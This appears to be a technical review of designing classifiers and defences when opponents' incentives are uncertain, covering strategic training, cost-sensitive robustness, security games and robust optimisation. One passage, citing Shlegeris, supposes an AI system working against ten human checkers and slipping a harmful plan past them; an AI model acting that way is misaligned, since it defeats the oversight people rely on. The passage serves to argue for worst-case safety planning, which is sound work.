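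The result also concerns the actual number of errors, so a classifier trained on unaltered data with a surrogate loss may still be poor after the designer raises the threshold. The result also doesn't account for the effort that people make. With a threshold of 1.25, every qualified applicant must move by 0.25 to be accepted, while a threshold of 0.9 is just as accurate and requires no effort from them.

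Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) restate the result in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* and add that gaming can only lower the accuracy of any given classifier. The second claim is wrong, because the threshold of 1.5 is 50 per cent accurate when nobody moves and 100 per cent accurate when everyone wants a positive label.

Hikri and Rosenfeld show that a designer can sometimes do better with gaming than without it, by revealing only a set of possible classifiers. In one of their examples, a firm announces that its interview will cover either problem-solving or algorithms, without saying which. Applicants who want to be certain of passing must prepare for both, which is too much work for many weak applicants. Geometrically, a cautious applicant moves only to a point that all the possible classifiers accept. Each classifier has a straight boundary, but the region they all accept can have corners,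 so it can separate groups that no single straight line could. The advantage depends on applicants insisting on certainty, and they tested it only with simulated users.

### How strategic training works

Ehrenberg and colleagues apply the same idea to image classifiers, where an opponent may want different errors for different classes. Their method, strategic training, minimises the largest expected loss L_u(f) over a chosen set U of utility tables rather than over all possible tables. A designer who has probabilities for the tables in U can average the loss over them instead of taking the maximum.

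With only one table in U, training differs from adversarial training only in the attack. For an image of class y, let T(y) be the set of labels that the opponent wants. The attack looks for the allowed perturbation that makes the network most confident in any one of them:

$$\hat\delta_u\in\arg\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \max_{y'\in T(y)}\ \hat p\,(y'\mid x+\delta),$$

where p̂ is the probability that the network gives to a label. To keep training stable, Ehrenberg and colleagues replace the intended target with a random one a tenth of the time.

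If U contains all 3.5 billion opponents with one target per class, there are too many tables to try in turn. The designer can instead find the worst target for each class separately, because the loss on images of dogs, for example, depends only on the table's row for dogs. This takes nine targeted attacks per image. The target must be the same for all dogs, because choosing the worst one for each image would mean assuming a hostile opponent again.

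This row-by-row search is exact only if U allows any combination of rows. Suppose sellers want their goods to look more valuable, but the designer doesn't know how they rank the classes, so U contains one table for each possible ranking. The worst row for one class may come from a different ranking than the worst row for another. The search would then defend against an opponent that is not in U, which is safe but more conservative than necessary.

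No search is needed for a set of opponents that a single table can represent. One such set is the opponents who only want errors within a category, whom Ehrenberg and colleagues call "semantic". Another is the "anti-semantic" opponents, who want errors across categories, such as a dog labelled as a truck.

The CIFAR-10 categories are animals (six kinds) and vehicles (four kinds). The categories for the German road signs (GTSRB) are circular signs, which mostly forbid or require something, and triangular signs, which warn. Opponents could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, using seven search steps in training and 20 in testing. With ResNet18, a common network design, each pass through CIFAR-10 took 144 seconds for strategic training and 85 for adversarial training. With VGG, an older design, strategic training was faster, at 61 seconds compared with 76.

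### Results when the assumed goals are right

The adversarially trained ResNet18 was 45.5 per cent accurate under the adversarial attack, but averaged 69.9 per cent against opponents with one target per class. Its accuracy ranged from 59.8 per cent against the hardest of these opponents to 77.3 per cent against the easiest, which is close to its clean accuracy of 79.8 per cent. Against opponents with three targets per class, it averaged 58.5 per cent.

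Strategic training against a known single-target opponent raised these accuracies further. Ehrenberg and colleagues sorted the opponents into ten groups by difficulty and tested 15 from each. The average gain was at least 6 points in every group and about 10 points against the easiest opponents. Gains shrank to about 3 points when opponents had many targets.

The easy opponents are mostly those who want errors across categories. Accuracy was lower when more classes had a target in their own category (correlation −0.84). A small change can make the network mistake a dog for a cat much more easily than for a truck, so a network that only has to withstand changes across categories can be both more robust and more accurate.

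Some of the gains against known single-target opponents look implausibly large. On CIFAR-100, a strategically trained ResNet18 was 76.4 per cent accurate under attack, compared with 50.5 per cent for an adversarially trained one. But the strategically trained model was only 53.9 per cent accurate on clean images. Accuracy under attack can't exceed clean accuracy if the opponent gains nothing from correct labels and leaves an image alone when the attack can't succeed.

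The likely explanation is that the attack in the experiment changed every image, even when it couldn't reach its target. If the opponent always tries to turn dogs into trucks, an image with a faint push towards "truck" is probably a dog, and the network can learn to use this clue, which a sensible attacker would not provide. The clue may also account for part of the gain on CIFAR-10, but it can't explain the improvement on clean images, which was large there. Clean accuracy averaged 90.6 per cent with random single-target opponents, compared with 79.8 per cent for adversarial training.

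The results for whole sets of opponents should be less affected, since the attack can push an image towards any of several labels. The table gives accuracies in per cent for the two convolutional networks. "Same" and "other" refer to the category of the labels the opponents want.

| Images and network | Wanted labels | Strategic accuracy, adversarial training | Strategic accuracy, strategic training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Clean accuracy, strategic training |
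|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG | same | 46.4 | 50.9 | 67.7 | 72.2 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | other | 56.8 | 69.8 | 67.7 | 80.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | same | 49.6 | 52.5 | 79.8 | 78.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | other | 67.4 | 73.4 | 79.8 | 85.1 |
| GTSRB, VGG | same | 47.2 | 58.3 | 80.5 | 82.4 |
| GTSRB, VGG | other | 63.2 | 71.2 | 80.5 | 88.2 |
| GTSRB, ResNet18 | same | 55.4 | 64.9 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
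| GTSRB, ResNet18 | other | 73.0 | 79.1 | 90.9 | 92.0 |

Strategic training gave higher strategic accuracy in all eight cases, by between 2.9 and 13 points, and higher clean accuracy in all but one.

Not all of this improvement comes from knowing the opponent's goals. On road signs, the ResNet18 trained against semantic opponents also did better under the adversarial attack, scoring 61.7 per cent compared with 53.9 for the adversarially trained network. A defence against fewer attacks shouldn't beat a successful defence against all of them, so something else about the training must have been better. One difference was the batch size, the number of images the network processes before each adjustment. Ehrenberg and colleagues used the size that suited each method. When they used the same size for both, the gain against semantic opponents fell from 9.5 points to 1.6, and clean accuracy was 3.3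 points lower than with adversarial training. Against anti-semantic opponents, a gain of 5.4 points remained.

The attack used in strategic training may also have helped. The VGG network trained on road signs against semantic opponents was 3.2 points better under the adversarial attack too, with the same batch size. Strategic training pushes images towards particular wrong labels, as Robey and colleagues' BETA attack does. Adversarial training with BETA would therefore be a fairer comparison, and would probably reduce some of the gains.

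The most convincing results are for anti-semantic opponents on CIFAR-10. With VGG, strategic training closed 40 per cent of the gap between the adversarially trained network's accuracy under anti-semantic attacks and an ordinary network's accuracy on clean images. The strategically trained networks were clearly less accurate than the adversarially trained ones under the adversarial attack (33.4 per cent compared with 45.5 for ResNet18), as we'd expect if they had given up protection against that attack to gain it against anti-semantic ones.

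The designer's gain also depends on how many opponents the assumption rules out. CIFAR-100 has 20 categories of five classes each, so a semantic opponent can want only four of the 99 wrong labels, and an anti-semantic one can want the other 95. Ruling out only four labels made little difference to robustness. Against anti-semantic opponents, VGG's accuracy was 20.2 per cent with strategic training and 20.5 with adversarial training, and ResNet18 gained only 0.6 points. Against semantic opponents, VGG gained 6.4 points and ResNet18 gained 3.4. VGG's clean accuracy still rose from 33.3 to 45.0 per cent with strategic training against anti-semantic opponents.

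Opponents who rank the classes fall in between. On CIFAR-10, strategic training raised accuracy against these opponents from 58.5 to 61.0 per cent for ResNet18 and from 47.1 to 51.0 per cent for VGG, averaged over ten random rankings.

To use this approach, a designer has to find out what opponents want. Sometimes it is obvious, as with sellers who want their goods to look more expensive. Ehrenberg and colleagues also tried to infer it from past attacks. When simulated opponents attacked an undefended network, every target could be identified from the wrong labels alone. Attacks on a robust network often failed, so the target could be identified from the labels in only 54 per cent of attacks by single-target opponents. The researchers identified all of the targets by comparing the perturbations with simulated attacks on each possible target. But that method needs the original image as well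 as the altered one. The researchers also used the same kind of attack to simulate the opponents and to identify their targets, so real attackers' targets would be harder to identify.

### Weighting errors by the defender's loss

A designer can also narrow a defence without knowing anything about the opponent, by deciding which errors matter. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Evans, 2018) uses a table C(y, y′) that gives the harm to whoever deploys the classifier when an attacker alters an input of class y so that the classifier labels it y′. Labelling malware as harmless, for instance, does more damage than the reverse.

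Their method builds on certified training, which calculates a guaranteed lower bound J on how far the true class's score stays above a given wrong class's score, whatever the attacker does within the budget. If J is positive for a wrong class, no allowed change can produce that label. The training objective has two parts. One is the ordinary loss on clean images, and the other is a penalty for each image,

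$$\log\Big(1+\sum_{y'}C(y,y')\,e^{-J(x,y')}\Big),$$

which is large if the network can't rule out a harmful label. Labels with C = 0 drop out of the sum, so the network spends no effort on them.

On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.2 per pixel value, this reduced the share of images without a guarantee against the chosen errors by about 30 to 90 per cent compared with certified training against all errors. For 4s that an attacker wants to turn into 9s, the share fell from 10.1 to 1.0 per cent. When half of all possible errors mattered, such as any error on an odd digit, it fell only from 14.5 to 10.0 per cent. Error on unaltered images hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 2/255, error on unaltered images fell in every case, for example from 31.8 to 27.9 per cent when only frogs labelled as birds mattered.

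Zhang and Evans also tested graded costs, using the example of a forger who alters the digits on a cheque. The harm grows with the square of the difference, so turning a 1 into a 7 has a cost of 36. When only increases mattered, the average cost fell from 2.25 to 0.95. This measure overstates the real loss because it adds up the costs of all the labels that can't be ruled out, while an attacker can obtain only one at a time. All these experiments used small networks, because certified training was not practical for large ones. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023) instead gets its guarantees from randomised smoothing, which labels an input by the most common answer over many noisy copies. It reports better results than earlier methods on standard and medical images.

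Cost-sensitive and strategic training defend against the same attacks if every entry in the tables is 0 or 1 and the harmful errors are the ones the opponent wants. They differ when the opponent's gains don't match the designer's losses. Suppose the designer loses 10 when a stop sign is labelled as a speed limit and 1 when it is labelled "yield", but the opponent only wants "yield". The designer can choose between two classifiers. With the first, the opponent can get 10 per cent of stop signs labelled as speed limits and none labelled "yield". With the second, the opponent can get 30 per cent labelled "yield" and none labelled as speed limits.

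Cost-sensitive training picks the second classifier because its worst-case expected loss per stop sign is 0.3, compared with 1 for the first. That limit holds whatever the opponent wants. Strategic training picks the first classifier because the assumed opponent cannot exploit it. The designer then loses nothing if the guess about the opponent is right, but up to 1 per stop sign if it is wrong.

Cost-sensitive training is therefore the safer choice for designers who know their own losses better than their opponent's goals. Designers who know both can use both, as Dalvi and colleagues did with a spam filter that uses the spammer's utilities to predict which messages will be changed and its own utilities to weigh each error.

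## What happens when the assumed incentives are wrong?

Strategic training defends only against the errors that opponents are assumed to want, which raises accuracy when the assumption is right. The main argument for worst-case design is that the assumption may not stay right. Once opponents learn which errors the designer has stopped defending against, they can aim for those instead.

### Why opponents might switch targets

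An opponent whose preferred error is blocked switches only to another error that it values. If it gains only when a stop sign is read as "yield", it has no reason to cause a "speed limit" reading, even if that error is undefended. But suppose it gains 1 from "yield" and 0.6 from "speed limit". As long as "yield" is within reach, every attack aims for it. A designer who concludes that "yield" is the opponent's only goal, and defends only against it, will then see attacks aimed at "speed limit", which the opponent valued all along but had no reason to target while "yield" was available.

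AI safety researchers make a more general case for planning for the worst. Shlegeris (2021), in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, distinguishes several reasons for doing so, and the relevant one here is that something is optimising against you. In his example, ten clever people check the plans of an AI system that is working against them, and the system probably finds a harmful plan that they miss. Harmful plans are a tiny share of all possible plans, but that doesn't protect the checkers, because the system is searching for harmful ones. Likewise, an opponent who wants an undefended label will look for it, even though it may be only one of 43.

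This reason for worst-case design does not apply when nothing is searching for the weak point. Shlegeris thinks that alignment researchers often overlook this difference. The process that trains an AI system may produce a dangerous one, but it does not search for one. If half of the systems it might produce were safe, the chance of getting a safe one would be about half, so the risk depends on how common the dangerous ones are. Mud and faded paint are hazards of this kind for a road-sign classifier.

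Shlegeris also writes that cryptographers assume an eavesdropper reads every message, because a method that works under that assumption also works when nobody is listening. The method protects messages in both cases, but it may still be a poor choice if its drawbacks are too great. One commenter on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* objected that in machine learning the best worst-case solution is usually unacceptably bad. Another expected most worst-case assumptions to make the problem impossible to solve.

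### Tests against the wrong opponent

Ehrenberg and colleagues tested their networks against an opponent who knows which errors the designer prepared for and attacks all the others. The table gives accuracy in per cent for VGG networks on CIFAR-10, where the two categories are animals and vehicles.

| Training | Unaltered images | Attacks within a category | Attacks across categories |
|---|---|---|---|
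| Ordinary | 89.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Adversarial | 67.7 | 46.4 | 56.8 |
| Strategic, within a category | 72.2 | 50.9 | 48.5 |
| Strategic, across categories | 80.3 | 23.8 | 69.8 |

Strategic training prepares a network only for the attacks its designer expects. If the designer expects errors across categories (the "anti-semantic" opponents), the network is 13 points more accurate under attack than an adversarially trained one when the assumption is right, and 22.6 points less accurate when attacks aim within a category instead. Strategic training therefore gives the higher average accuracy under attack as long as fewer than about 37 per cent of attacks aim within a category. A network trained against errors within a category gains 4.5 points if the assumption is right and loses 8.3 if it is wrong, so it does better on average as long as fewer than about 35 per cent of attacks aim across categories.

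These limits assume that the mix of attacks does not depend on the defence. Opponents who would accept any error would all aim for errors within a category when facing the network trained against errors across categories, because those attacks succeed far more often. The limits are more useful if each opponent wants only one kind of error and the designer is unsure how many opponents want each kind.

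Even the worst result, 23.8 per cent, is far better than the 0.1 per cent of an ordinary network. Ehrenberg and colleagues suggest that the directions in which different attacks push an image overlap. This is plausible, because making the network mistake a dog for either a cat or a truck means making it less confident that the image is a dog, so training that protects this confidence should help in both cases. The network had also seen some attacks towards the undefended labels during training, because strategic training replaces a tenth of the intended targets with random ones. The network trained against errors across categories, for example, still saw animals pushed towards other animals about 5 per cent of the time.

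Training against attacks that are hard to defend against protects against easier ones better than the reverse. Errors within a category are easier for an opponent to cause, and the network trained against them lost much less when the opponent switched to the other kind of error. Tests with several targets per class also support this. Against the hardest opponents, accuracy fell as the number of targets rose from one to three, but a fourth made no further difference. A few labels therefore seem to account for most of the difficulty, and a designer who wants a smaller set of targets should be most reluctant to leave those out.

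Wrong assumptions about incentives leave less protection when they are very specific. On CIFAR-10, ResNet18 networks trained against one random single-target opponent averaged 30.2 per cent accuracy under the adversarial attack, compared with 45.5 per cent for adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, they averaged 8.0 per cent, compared with 21.8 per cent.

### Hedging

A designer can hedge by giving other opponents some weight in training. If u is the assumed utility and U the set of utilities considered possible, Ehrenberg and colleagues minimise

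$$(1-\varepsilon)\,L_u(f)\;+\;\varepsilon\,\frac{1}{|U|-1}\sum_{u'\in U,\;u'\neq u}L_{u'}(f).$$

During training, each batch of images faces the assumed opponent with probability 1 − ε and a random other opponent with probability ε. A designer who sets ε = 0 trusts the assumption completely, while setting ε = 1 averages the training over all the other opponents.

Against opponents with one target per class, hedging weakened the network surprisingly little when the assumption was right. At ε = 0.8, the hedged network still beat adversarial training, even against the hardest opponent. When the assumption was wrong and the network faced whichever single-target opponent did it the most damage, a larger ε helped, but even ε = 1 gave less protection than adversarial training. This is expected because training minimises the average loss, while the test measures the maximum. With ten classes, only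 about a ninth of the random attacks on a class target each wrong label, so a network can have a low average loss and still be weak against one particular label.

Hedging worked better when the designer had the category right and only the exact target wrong. The network was trained against the easiest opponent, then tested against the worst opponent among those who wanted errors across categories. It quickly caught up with the adversarially trained network as ε grew, and was slightly ahead at about ε = 0.7.

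Another experiment may offer a better hedge, although Ehrenberg and colleagues do not present it as one. The opponent values two wrong labels per class and prefers one of them. In training, the simulated attack targets the preferred label, then the other, and in one version falls back on an adversarial attack if both fail. When the preferred labels were harder to reach than the others, this fallback raised accuracy against the assumed opponent from 57.4 to 60.6 per cent, clean accuracy from 77.4 to 82.5 and adversarial accuracy from 30.5 to 43.3. When the preferred labels were easier to reach, it lowered accuracy against the assumed opponent by one point but raised clean accuracy by 8.7 points and adversarial accuracy by 12.8.

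The fallback may improve accuracy on clean images because it removes the clue to the true class that a failed targeted attack leaves behind. The experiment covered only two opponents on one network design, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

### Can past attacks reveal an opponent's goals?

Attacks on a robust network often fail, so the wrong labels don't always show what the opponent wanted. Ehrenberg and colleagues tried to reconstruct the whole utility table from such labels, assuming they knew how many targets each class had. They recovered 9 of 10 targets for an opponent with one target per class, 17 of 20 with two, and 23 of 30 with three.

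Individual attacks became easier to explain as the number of targets grew. The label revealed a true target in 54 per cent of attacks with one target per class and 86 per cent with three, because an opponent with more targets is more likely to reach one of them. But the successes were mostly on easy targets, and attacks aimed at hard ones left little evidence.

A designer needs to know about the missing entries because they are labels that the opponent wants but cannot yet reach. If the designer stops defending against them, they may come within reach. Comparing perturbations avoids this problem but requires the original images.

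People who plan patrols against poachers have a similar problem. According to *Three Strategies to Success* (Haghtalab, Fang and colleagues, 2016), existing methods for learning how attackers behave either rely on strong assumptions about the data or gather new data with algorithms that are likely to choose very poor patrols while they learn.

### When the cost of gaming is uncertain

In the basic model of strategic classification, the designer knows that people want a positive label but may not know how far they can move to get it. Suppose unqualified applicants start at 0, qualified ones start at 0.1, and everyone can raise their score by up to r. A threshold makes no errors if it is above r and at most r + 0.1.

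If the designer believes r is 0.75, a threshold of 0.8 looks perfect. But if r is really 0.6, qualified applicants only reach 0.7 and the classifier rejects them all. A designer who makes the opposite mistake might choose 0.65, and the classifier would then accept all the unqualified applicants, because they can reach 0.75.

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove that this can happen with any error in the assumed cost. In their model the cost of a move is a non-decreasing function of its length, and a matrix determines how expensive each direction is. Take any two different cost matrices and any number s between 0 and ½. Then there is a distribution of applicants such that

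- for each cost, some linear classifier makes no errors after people respond under that cost;
- every linear classifier with no errors under cost 1 has an error of s under cost 2, and every one with no errors under cost 2 has an error of 1 − s under cost 1.

The last clause of the published theorem mistakenly names cost 2 twice, but the proof gives the version above. In the example, cost 1 is the one that lets people move 0.75, and s is the share of applicants who are qualified. With s = ½, a classifier that is perfect under either cost is right at most half the time under the other.

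The theorem holds for a distribution chosen after the two costs, and the smaller the difference between the costs, the closer together the two classes are in that distribution. A small error in the assumed cost therefore doesn't ruin a classifier on every dataset. On a line with a gap g between the classes, one threshold can be perfect for every r from a to b if b − a is less than g, and it must be above b and at most a + g. If qualified applicants started at 1 instead of 0.1, a threshold of 1 would be perfect whether r was 0.6 or 0.75.

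Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld explain why it isn't safe to overestimate how far people can move. Qualified applicants who would otherwise be rejected also move, and their movement corrects errors. A designer who expects too much movement sets the threshold too high and rejects these applicants. A larger reach is therefore not simply a worse case, unlike a larger attack budget when every opponent wants errors.

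They also examine a less contrived distribution, in which the two classes are equally common and form round bell-shaped clouds with standard deviation σ. Let m be the distance from each centre to the midpoint between them, and e the error in how far the designer expects people to move towards the other side. If Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, the wrong cost increases the error rate by

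$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sigma}\right)-\frac12\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{m-e}{\sigma}\right)+\Phi\!\left(\frac{m+e}{\sigma}\right)\right].$$

If m is 2σ, a designer who assumes the right cost gets 97.7 per cent accuracy. A small error e in the expected movement barely lowers this, by 0.2 percentage points when e is 0.2σ, but the loss grows to 5.7 points when e is σ and 22.7 points when e is 2σ.

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld warn that a small error in the assumed cost of changing a feature can cause a large error in how far people are expected to move. If one unit of change costs 0.1, someone with a utility of 1 at stake can move 10 units, but a designer who believes the cost is 0.05 expects 20. For a feature that costs 1 per unit, the same error of 0.05 changes the expected movement only from 1 to about 1.05. Errors in the assumed cost therefore matter most for features that people can change easily.

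#### Minimising over a set of costs

Their remedy is to choose a set C of plausible costs and minimise the largest loss over it. For a linear classifier with weights β, let k_c(β) be the most by which anyone can raise their score under cost c. Using a surrogate loss, the problem is

$$\min_{\beta}\ \max_{c\in C}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max\{0,\;1-y\,(\beta^{\top}x+k_c(\beta))\}\Big],$$

where y is +1 for qualified people and −1 for the others. A larger k lowers the loss on qualified people and raises it on unqualified ones, so the worst cost may be at either end of the range or in between.

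The cost affects the loss only through k, and each person's loss is piecewise linear in k. The algorithm can therefore find the worst cost for a given classifier by checking only the two ends of k's range and the points where the slope changes. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss under that cost, and repeats. The movement of qualified people makes the problem non-convex, so the algorithm could get stuck at a suboptimal classifier, but Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld show that a penalty proportional to k_c(β) removes this difficulty. The gap between the worst-case penalised loss and its minimum then shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds.

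The guarantee covers only costs in C, and the paper contains no experiments on data. Optimising over a set of costs also can't produce a useful classifier if the classes are too close together. In the example with a gap of 0.1, no threshold works for both r = 0.6 and r = 0.75, so the best worst-case error equals the share of the smaller class, which is no better than accepting everyone or rejecting everyone, whichever is right for the larger class.

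### When today's classifier changes tomorrow's costs

A fixed set of costs may also be wrong because the classifier itself changes them. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) gives the example of American colleges that stopped requiring admission tests during the COVID-19 pandemic. Demand and prices for test preparation fell, while applicants spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities. Applicants still had the same goal, but the cheapest way to reach it had changed.

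In one model, a university chooses a classifier in each of two years. It knows this year's costs, and the weights of this year's classifier determine which costs are possible next year. The university therefore chooses its first classifier to minimise this year's loss plus the largest loss that next year's costs could cause. It can choose the second classifier after seeing next year's costs.

Alhanouti and colleagues tested this on artificial applicants based on real statistics about test scores and activities. They compared their method with one that ignores the effect on future costs. The table gives the average numbers per 100 applicants in each year.

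| | Planning ahead | Ignoring the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Errors, year 1 | 26.8 | 25.9 |
| Errors, year 2 | 7.4 | 23.7 |
| Unqualified applicants who gamed the rule, both years | 15.7 | 41.1 |
| Qualified applicants who gamed the rule, both years | 23.7 | 11.0 |

The university makes about one more error in the first year and about 16 fewer in the second. Qualified applicants bear part of the burden, since more than twice as many of them have to alter their applications.

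The size of the benefit depends on an assumed link between weights and costs, and Alhanouti and colleagues chose the numbers for that link themselves. Halving every weight, including the constant term, leaves all of a linear classifier's decisions unchanged, but in this model it raises the cost of gaming the following year. Real applicants would have no reason to react. Unless the university fixes the overall scale of the weights, some of the improvement may come from this feature of the model.

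### Guards and uncertain targets

Security planners have studied unknown incentives for longer. In a security game, a defender with too few guards to cover every target assigns them at random, using probabilities the defender chooses. The attacker observes these probabilities and picks the target with the highest expected payoff. Airports and the US Coast Guard have used such models, but it is hard to know how much a terrorist values each target.

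*Security Games with Interval Uncertainty* (Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich, 2013) assumes only that each of the attacker's payoffs lies in a known interval. For given guard probabilities, each target has a lowest possible payoff to the attacker, and the attacker can guarantee the highest of these. The defender can ignore any target whose best possible payoff is below that guarantee, since no attacker with payoffs in the intervals would choose it. The defender then chooses the guard probabilities that maximise its lowest payoff over the remaining targets. Narrower intervals rule out more targets and so allow a less conservative defence.

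In 200 random games, this defence did only slightly worse than one designed for the attacker's exact payoffs when those payoffs were correct. In further tests, the payoffs followed known probability distributions, and a defender who treated the average payoffs as certain did poorly in every kind of game. The worst-case method was competitive with methods designed for such distributions. For these tests, Kiekintveld and colleagues set each interval to the payoff's average plus or minus a multiple of its standard deviation. They picked the multiple that gave the best results in each setting, which makes the method look somewhat better than it is.

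*Regret-Based Optimization and Preference Elicitation for Stackelberg Security Games with Uncertainty* (Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues, 2014) argues that the worst-case defence can still be extremely conservative. It proposes minimising the largest regret, which is the gap between the defender's payoff and the best payoff it could have had if it had known the attacker's payoffs. The paper's example has one guard and three targets, and at each target the attacker's reward is between 0 and 10 and its penalty between −4 and 0. The table shows the defender's payoffs and the expected payoffs calculated from the paper's two defences.

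| Target attacked | Payoff if guarded | Payoff if unguarded | Worst-case defence | Regret defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | −7 | −6.00 | −6.66 |
| 2 | 5 | −6 | −6.00 | −1.16 |
| 3 | 3 | −5 | −5.00 | −3.24 |

The worst-case defence always guards target 1, where a guard improves the outcome by only 1 point. The regret defence guards the three targets with probabilities 0.34, 0.44 and 0.22. Its lowest payoff is 0.66 below that of the worst-case defence, but its payoff is 4.84 higher if the attacker prefers target 2.

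Nguyen and colleagues give a largest regret of 11 for the worst-case defence and 6.2 for the regret defence. The second figure is too low. Suppose the attacker gains 2.1 at target 1 if it is unguarded and loses 4 if it is guarded. At target 2, the attacker gains 0.01 if it is unguarded and nothing if it is guarded. Under the regret defence, target 1 is worth 2.1 × 0.66 − 4 × 0.34 = 0.026 to the attacker, just enough to make it the best choice, and the defender gets −6.66. If the defender had guarded target 1 with probability 0.35 and target 2 with probability 0.65, the attacker would have chosen target 2 and the defender would have got 1.15. The largest regret is therefore at least 7.8, still well below 11.

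### What evidence justifies a smaller set?

If opponents have never attacked a label, that is only weak evidence that nobody wants it, because they may have had a better option. The evidence is much stronger if they ignored the label even when their preferred ones were blocked. It also helps to have an explanation of why an error is worthless to them. For example, spammers gain nothing when a filter blocks legitimate email.

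A designer who can replace a classifier quickly can start with a narrow set and see which attacks occur. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld point out that this is impossible or too harmful in some areas, such as financial regulation or vaccination during an epidemic. In those areas, designers need evidence before they deploy a classifier, for example from experiments like the one in Kenya that measure how hard people find it to change their behaviour.

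Experts can also supply some of the missing information about payoffs. Nguyen and colleagues let the defender ask them whether a target's payoffs lie above or below the midpoints of their intervals. Narrowing an interval often doesn't improve the defence, so the researchers choose questions by how much the answers should reduce the defender's maximum regret. In games with 20 targets, their best practical method reduced it significantly faster than asking random questions.

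Good evidence about payoffs does not remove all of a defender's uncertainty. Nguyen, Jiang and Tambe warn in *Stop the Compartmentalization* that defenders are often also unsure how rational the attacker is and how closely their own plan will be followed. An attacker who chooses badly may hit a target that the payoffs seemed to rule out.

Designers can also measure the effect of a wrong assumption before deployment by attacking their own classifier to cause the errors they assumed opponents would not want. In this test, the VGG network prepared only for errors across categories scored 22.6 points lower than adversarial training. To justify that choice, the designer would need strong evidence that few opponents want errors within a category. The network prepared for errors within a category scored 8.3 points lower, but its possible gain was also smaller.

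## When does the worst case give a useless answer?

A designer with little evidence about which errors opponents want may keep the uncertainty set large. This protects against surprises, but solving the worst-case problem correctly may then not help the designer choose. The best achievable guarantee may be too weak to matter, or several very different options may share it. The worst-case loss may also rank options exactly as the ordinary loss does, or no option may achieve anything in the worst case.

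### Guarantees that promise too little

Kurtz and van Parys give the example of a company that has to place a delivery hub in a region. Customers' frustration grows with the square of their distance from the hub, so the best place is their average location. The company has only a prediction of where they will be. Its uncertainty set contains every distribution reachable from the predicted one by moving customers an average distance of at most γ within the region.

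If γ is zero, the hub goes to the predicted average. As γ grows, the hub moves towards the centre of the smallest circle that contains the region. Once the set includes every possible distribution, the hub stays at that centre regardless of the data. In Kurtz and van Parys's numerical example, the hub reaches the centre at γ = 0.25, and larger sets don't move it.

A road 100 kilometres long makes the calculation simple. Suppose the company predicts that all customers will live at kilometre 0. The most damaging distribution puts as many of them as allowed, a share of γ/100, at the far end. A hub at kilometre μ, in the first half of the road, then has an average cost of

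$$\Big(1-\frac{\gamma}{100}\Big)\mu^2+\frac{\gamma}{100}(100-\mu)^2=\mu^2+\gamma(100-2\mu).$$

For γ up to 50, the best hub is at μ = γ.

| γ | Best hub | Guaranteed cost | Cost if the prediction is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | km 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | km 1 | 99 | 1 |
| 10 | km 10 | 900 | 100 |
| 50 or more | km 50 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

In the last row, the guarantee depends only on the length of the road. Nobody can live more than 50 kilometres from its middle, so the company could have promised 2,500 without any prediction.

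Kurtz and van Parys call a guarantee vacuous when even the lowest worst-case cost is very large. This can happen even when γ is small, because they prove that this cost is at least γ/2 times the radius of the region until γ reaches twice that radius. On a road of 10,000 kilometres with γ = 1, the guaranteed cost is 9,999, since one customer in 10,000 might live at the far end. The hub is still at kilometre 1, which is a sensible place for it, so a weak guarantee doesn't always mean a bad decision. But if the road has no end, every hub has an infinite worst-case cost, and the rule gives no way to choose between them.

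Designers often have no good way to choose a smaller set, but measurements can provide one when the unknown is an average. If N independent measurements have normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, the error of their mean is at most σ√(2 ln(2/δ)/N) with probability at least 1 − δ. With σ = 10 and δ = 5 per cent, this bound is 2.7 for 100 measurements and 0.27 for 10,000, so the set shrinks as data accumulate.

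Neural network predictions seldom come with such a bound. Kurtz and van Parys call a prediction "wild" if it is usually accurate but its provable error limit is far larger than its typical error. An uncertainty set that covers the provable limit is too large to be useful, while one that covers only typical errors gives no guarantee when the network is badly wrong.

### Ties in the worst case

Suppose a planner wants to split a network of three nodes into two groups so that the links between the groups have the highest total value. The links from node 1 to nodes 2 and 3 are each worth 4 + 2μ, and the link between nodes 2 and 3 is worth 3 + μ. The planner knows only that μ lies between −1 and 1. Separating node 1 from the others is worth 8 + 4μ, and separating node 2 or node 3 alone is worth 7 + 3μ.

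| Node on its own | μ = −1 | μ = 0 | μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node 1 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Node 2 or node 3 | 4 | 7 | 10 |

These values are gains, so the worst-case rule is to choose the split with the highest minimum. All three splits have a minimum of 4, and software that solves the worst-case problem may return any of them. But separating node 1 is better for every μ above −1.

Iancu and Trichakis raised this problem for linear programmes in *Pareto Efficiency in Robust Optimization* (2013). They proposed keeping a worst-case optimum only if no other option does at least as well in every case and better in at least one. They call such solutions Pareto robustly optimal.

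Replacing a worst-case optimum with an option that does at least as well in every case does not lower the guaranteed utility. The new option's minimum is at least as high, so it is also a worst-case optimum.

To find such a solution, the planner picks the tied option with the highest value at some case strictly inside the uncertainty set, such as μ = 0. This works if the set is convex and each option's value changes linearly with the unknown. Suppose another option did at least as well everywhere and better somewhere. Its advantage would be a linear function that is never negative and is positive somewhere, so it would be positive at every interior point, including μ = 0. The planner would then have picked that option instead.

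According to Iancu and Trichakis, the extra problems are no more complex than the original one. Their tests on investment portfolios, inventories and project schedules showed a significant potential gain.

How often this matters depends on the uncertainty set. In the network, one unknown moves all the links together. Bertsimas, ten Eikelder and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Adaptive Robust Optimality via a Fourier-Motzkin Elimination Lens*, write that robust problems usually have several worst-case optima, which can perform very differently outside the worst case.

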